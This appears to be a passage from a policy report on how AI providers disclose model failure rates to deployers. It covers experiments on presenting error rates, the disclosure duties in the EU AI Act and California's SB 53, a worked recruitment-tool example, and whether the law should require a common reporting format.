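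- **Unclear rules.** About 79% had trouble interpreting policies on managing risk. One interviewee's company banned "untrusted" software from outside suppliers without clearly defining the term.

A provider's good reputation is a poor substitute for a model's failure rate, although relying on it saves time. Models from the same company can fail at very different rates, as Anthropic's did in its browser tests without safeguards.

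The incident reports suggest that developers may also worry too little about how people use their software. Irresponsible or unintended use played a part in 30.9% of the incidents, yet survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns. Unreliable models played a part in 50.3%. These percentages are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often models fail.

The interviewees typically had several years of experience with software and machine learning. Non-expert deployers know less, so they probably check less before choosing a model and rely more on reputation.

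### Experiments on showing AI error rates

None of the experiments found from 2025 and 2026 showed people the same AI failure rate in different formats and then measured whether they adopted the system, supervised it or relied on its answers. The closest experiments varied something other than the format.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on cues that might make people more careful, such as highlighted output, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, and the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Cues like these can alert users to possible errors without giving deployers a failure rate they could use to plan a budget.

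*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw and whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks. The researchers predicted that people would use the AI less after seeing more errors, and that errors on easy tasks would reduce use more than errors on hard ones. The study concerns what people learn from their own trials, not how they react to a published figure.

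*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several ways of helping people decide when to follow an AI system's advice. Showing people the system's confidence in an answer helped them rely on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. People also liked information that let them make comparisons, but as with RiskRAG, liking a feature didn't mean that it improved decisions, and they still tended to follow the system when it was wrong. A confidence score might help the booking company decide which appointments to check, but the owner would still need the failure rate to choose a model.

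Researchers could test how the format of a failure rate affects deployers' decisions. They could offer small-business owners a simulated booking assistant, state its failure rate in one of several formats, and ask them to decide whether to spend real money on a calendar check. The check would pay for itself only above a certain failure rate, so one option would be better than the other, unlike in the RiskRAG experiment, where participants chose between two equally good models.

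Such a test wouldn't need to be very large if the format had a strong effect. With about 145 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one the 30-year figure made in the flood insurance experiment. Detecting a change from 76% to 82%, like the one among RiskRAG's developers, would take more than 700 people in each group.

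## What the law makes providers tell deployers

Providers have mostly decided for themselves what to put in a model card. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some disclosures, but neither requires providers to give deployers a rate for rare failures.

Under the AI Act, if a company buys a general-purpose model from another company and builds a recruitment tool on it, the company that builds the tool is the tool's provider and the employer that uses it is the deployer. Simpler names for the three companies are the model provider, the toolmaker and the employer.

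### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest disclosure rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Under Article 13 of the amended text published by the European Commission, the toolmaker must give the employer instructions for use that state the tool's level of accuracy, the metrics behind it, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances in which the tool could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Article 15 repeats the requirement to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

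A statement that the tool is 95% accurate could meet the accuracy requirement. The metric would usually show what the toolmaker counted, such as CVs sorted correctly, but neither article requires the number of tests, an upper bound or a separate rate for rare failures. The Commission's guideline for drug companies is more demanding and includes the rule of three.

Article 53 requires the model provider to give the toolmaker documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and contains at least the items in Annex XII. These include the licence, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and information on the training data. Test results, failure rates and known limitations aren't on the list. The provider must record its evaluation results, but in a separate file that authorities can request.

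| Provision | Who informs whom | What it covers about failures | Assumed reader | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | Toolmaker to employer | Accuracy, metrics and foreseeable risks | Someone who uses the tool | December 2027 |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Model provider to toolmaker | A "good understanding" of limitations | A developer | August 2025 |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Model provider to authorities, on request | Evaluation results | A regulator | August 2025 |
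| Article 25 | Model provider to toolmaker | Whatever the toolmaker needs to comply | A developer | December 2027 |

None of these provisions requires a tail failure rate, a denominator or an uncertainty range.

Article 13 comes closest to addressing non-expert readers, because it requires instructions to be "comprehensible to deployers". VDE, a German engineering association, takes this to mean that the provider must tailor the instructions to the competence of the people using the system. Article 53 is written for developers. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that companies need to understand a model to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties.

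The owner of the booking company would get the document for developers. Her assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the model provider only has to give her the Annex XII information, which includes the model's number of parameters but not how often it invents an appointment. If she uses a free, open-source model, its provider may not have to give her even that. The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones.

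### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 15 and 25. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment among the stand-alone systems.

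Some recruitment tools may never have to come with the new instructions. The rules cover a tool that was on sale before they apply only if its design later changes significantly. However, makers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that the duties on model providers have applied to new models since August 2025, that older models have until 2027 to comply, and that the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026. For the most advanced models, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. So the Commission can now enforce only one duty to inform deployers, and that duty assumes the deployer is a developer and does not list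 test results among the information to be provided.

The Omnibus also changed the rules on staff training. Companies must still take measures to support "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that stricter training duties had burdened especially smaller firms. That concern is fair, but the change means the toolmaker can't assume the employer's staff know how to read an accuracy figure.

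### How a recruitment tool could hide a rare failure

Suppose the recruitment tool summarises CVs and ranks applicants. Once in 5,000 CVs, the underlying model writes that an applicant was dismissed from a previous job when the CV mentions no dismissal. At a staffing agency that handles 200,000 applications a year, the tool would wrongly report a dismissal for about 40 people.

1. The model provider notices in its own tests that the model sometimes adds false details to summaries. It records the results in the file for authorities.
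2. It sends the toolmaker the Annex XII information and a sentence warning that the model "may produce inaccurate statements". The Act doesn't define a "good understanding" of limitations, so the provider can argue that this is enough. It can also withhold details that it considers trade secrets.
3. The toolmaker tests its product on 1,000 CVs. There is an 82% chance that none of the summaries contains an invented dismissal. It finds that the tool sorts 95% of applicants correctly.
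4. The agency receives instructions that give the accuracy as 95%. Its staff expect some poor rankings, but they have no reason to check whether a dismissal is real.

Counting the invented dismissals as errors would have lowered the tool's accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. The instructions could instead have given an upper bound, such as "no invented dismissals in 1,000 CVs, so the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000". That would have warned the agency that invented dismissals might affect up to 600 applicants a year.

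The law sets a minimum for what the toolmaker discloses. The toolmaker must look for foreseeable risks, and someone could lose a job because of a false dismissal, so leaving out a failure it knew about would probably be illegal. It could probably still comply by mentioning the failure without giving a rate.

Article 25 could close part of this gap from December 2027. It requires the model provider and the toolmaker to have a written agreement on the information the toolmaker needs to comply with the Act. The toolmaker could use this agreement to ask how often per summary the model adds false details and how many summaries the provider tested. But a small toolmaker may not know what to ask for, and it has little bargaining power against a large provider. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish free model contract terms for these agreements, which could include a standard request for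 failure rates.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests information that suppliers could share to support compliance with Article 15, including average performance, how much it varies between uses, and what can make it worse. The last two would help explain a rare failure, but the list doesn't include the failure's rate. Schnurr also suggests that suppliers report serious incidents from other products built on the same model. These reports could matter more than any test, because a failure too rare for one toolmaker to see may already have happened to another's customers. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind the paper, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.

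The strongest wording in the Act applies when a toolmaker turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a recruitment tool. The chatbot's provider must then pass on "known limitations and failure modes", though not their rates. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Schnurr thinks model providers should be able to exempt themselves from the written agreement in a similar way, unless they knew about the high-risk use and accepted it. This would protect a supplier whose model ends up in a product it never agreed to support, but a toolmaker that ignored the terms would have less information about a riskier use.

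### What California's SB 53 adds

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", models. The law firm ZwillGen says they must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model. If a developer has annual revenue above $500 million, its report must also include the results of catastrophic risk assessments and describe any role that outside evaluators played, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

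These reports are public, but they cover risks far from most deployers' concerns. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Failures such as phantom appointments and invented dismissals fall outside that definition. The analysis also notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a developer can describe even a catastrophic risk without giving a probability.

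The main audience for SB 53's disclosures is the government. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review of the law. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy by having companies disclose how they manage risks and letting government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A deployer might eventually benefit if regulators found a problem and made the provider fix it.

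*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an early example, a complaint by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleging that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of its models. The complaint is only an allegation, but it shows that a public disclosure duty lets outsiders notice when a document is missing. They would have more trouble noticing a missing failure rate, because SB 53 doesn't require one.

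### Do technical standards say how to state an error rate?

Standards could supply the detail that the AI Act leaves out. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write them for high-risk systems, but the standards are late, which was one reason for postponing the rules. In July 2026, Danish Standards reported in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that work on them was continuing. Until they appear, providers have to interpret "accuracy" for themselves. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in Article 15's rules on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors and faults.

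Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has tried to turn the article into a checklist. Its *Article 15* includes a yes-or-no question about whether the toolmaker has documented the system's "accuracy, error rates and limits". The question mentions error rates, which the law's own article doesn't, but a toolmaker that reported 95% accuracy and a 5% error rate could answer yes even though the second figure adds nothing to the first.

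In the United States, the safety organisation UL published UL 3115 in 2026 for products that use AI. Gao and colleagues say it covers both physical products and purely digital ones, including customer-service applications built on language models, so it could apply to a booking assistant. It gives guidelines on robustness, privacy, bias and transparency, for use alongside existing product standards. They mention no rule for stating an error rate.

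### Should the law require a common format?

A mandatory format would help deployers compare providers, whose prompt injection figures aren't yet comparable. It would also make candour less of a disadvantage, since every provider would have to publish. A common format would save work too. Schnurr recommends shared templates because they spare suppliers and customers from repeatedly negotiating the same information. This would help small deployers most.

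One objection is that providers would fill in the form only to comply. Much of the risk text in model cards is already copied from other cards, and a legal requirement could lead to more copying. A number is harder to copy convincingly if the provider must also state the model version, the test dates and the counts of failures and tests. A provider could still run an easy test and report the results accurately. No format can prevent that, but a deployer who could see the test might notice that it was easy.

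What the form should measure is also open to question. Schnurr warns that rigid guidance could soon be out of date, and the European standards bodies' delays suggest the details are hard to settle. But some parts are settled. Any provider that has run a test can report its counts, its definition of failure and the upper bound. The rule of three is decades old and doesn't depend on how an AI model works.

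However, agreeing on these parts would make figures look comparable before they are. If one provider tested ordinary customer conversations and another hired professional attackers, presenting their rates in the same format would mislead deployers more than reporting them in different documents. A mandatory format should therefore group results by type of test and label them clearly. Fair comparisons would still need shared independent tests, like those proposed for child-safety classifiers.

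Providers also worry about trade secrets. According to Schnurr, they may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive, and attackers could exploit details of a system's weaknesses. He suggests publishing general information, sharing sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive to regulators or a trusted third party. This works well for the wording of a successful attack but less well for failure rates, because deployers can't compare figures that each provider shares in confidence. The argument for secrecy is also weaker for rates than for code or training data, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish many failure rates.

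A heavy disclosure duty could also lead suppliers to keep their models out of high-risk products. Schnurr gives medical treatment as an area where the loss could be serious. This risk is a reason to keep the form short and ask for results that providers already have, instead of requiring new tests for every possible use.

The Commission could try adding the provider's existing test results, with their denominators and upper bounds, to Annex XII without a new law. The annex already lists the number of parameters. Article 53 lets the Commission amend it "in light of evolving technological developments", unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.
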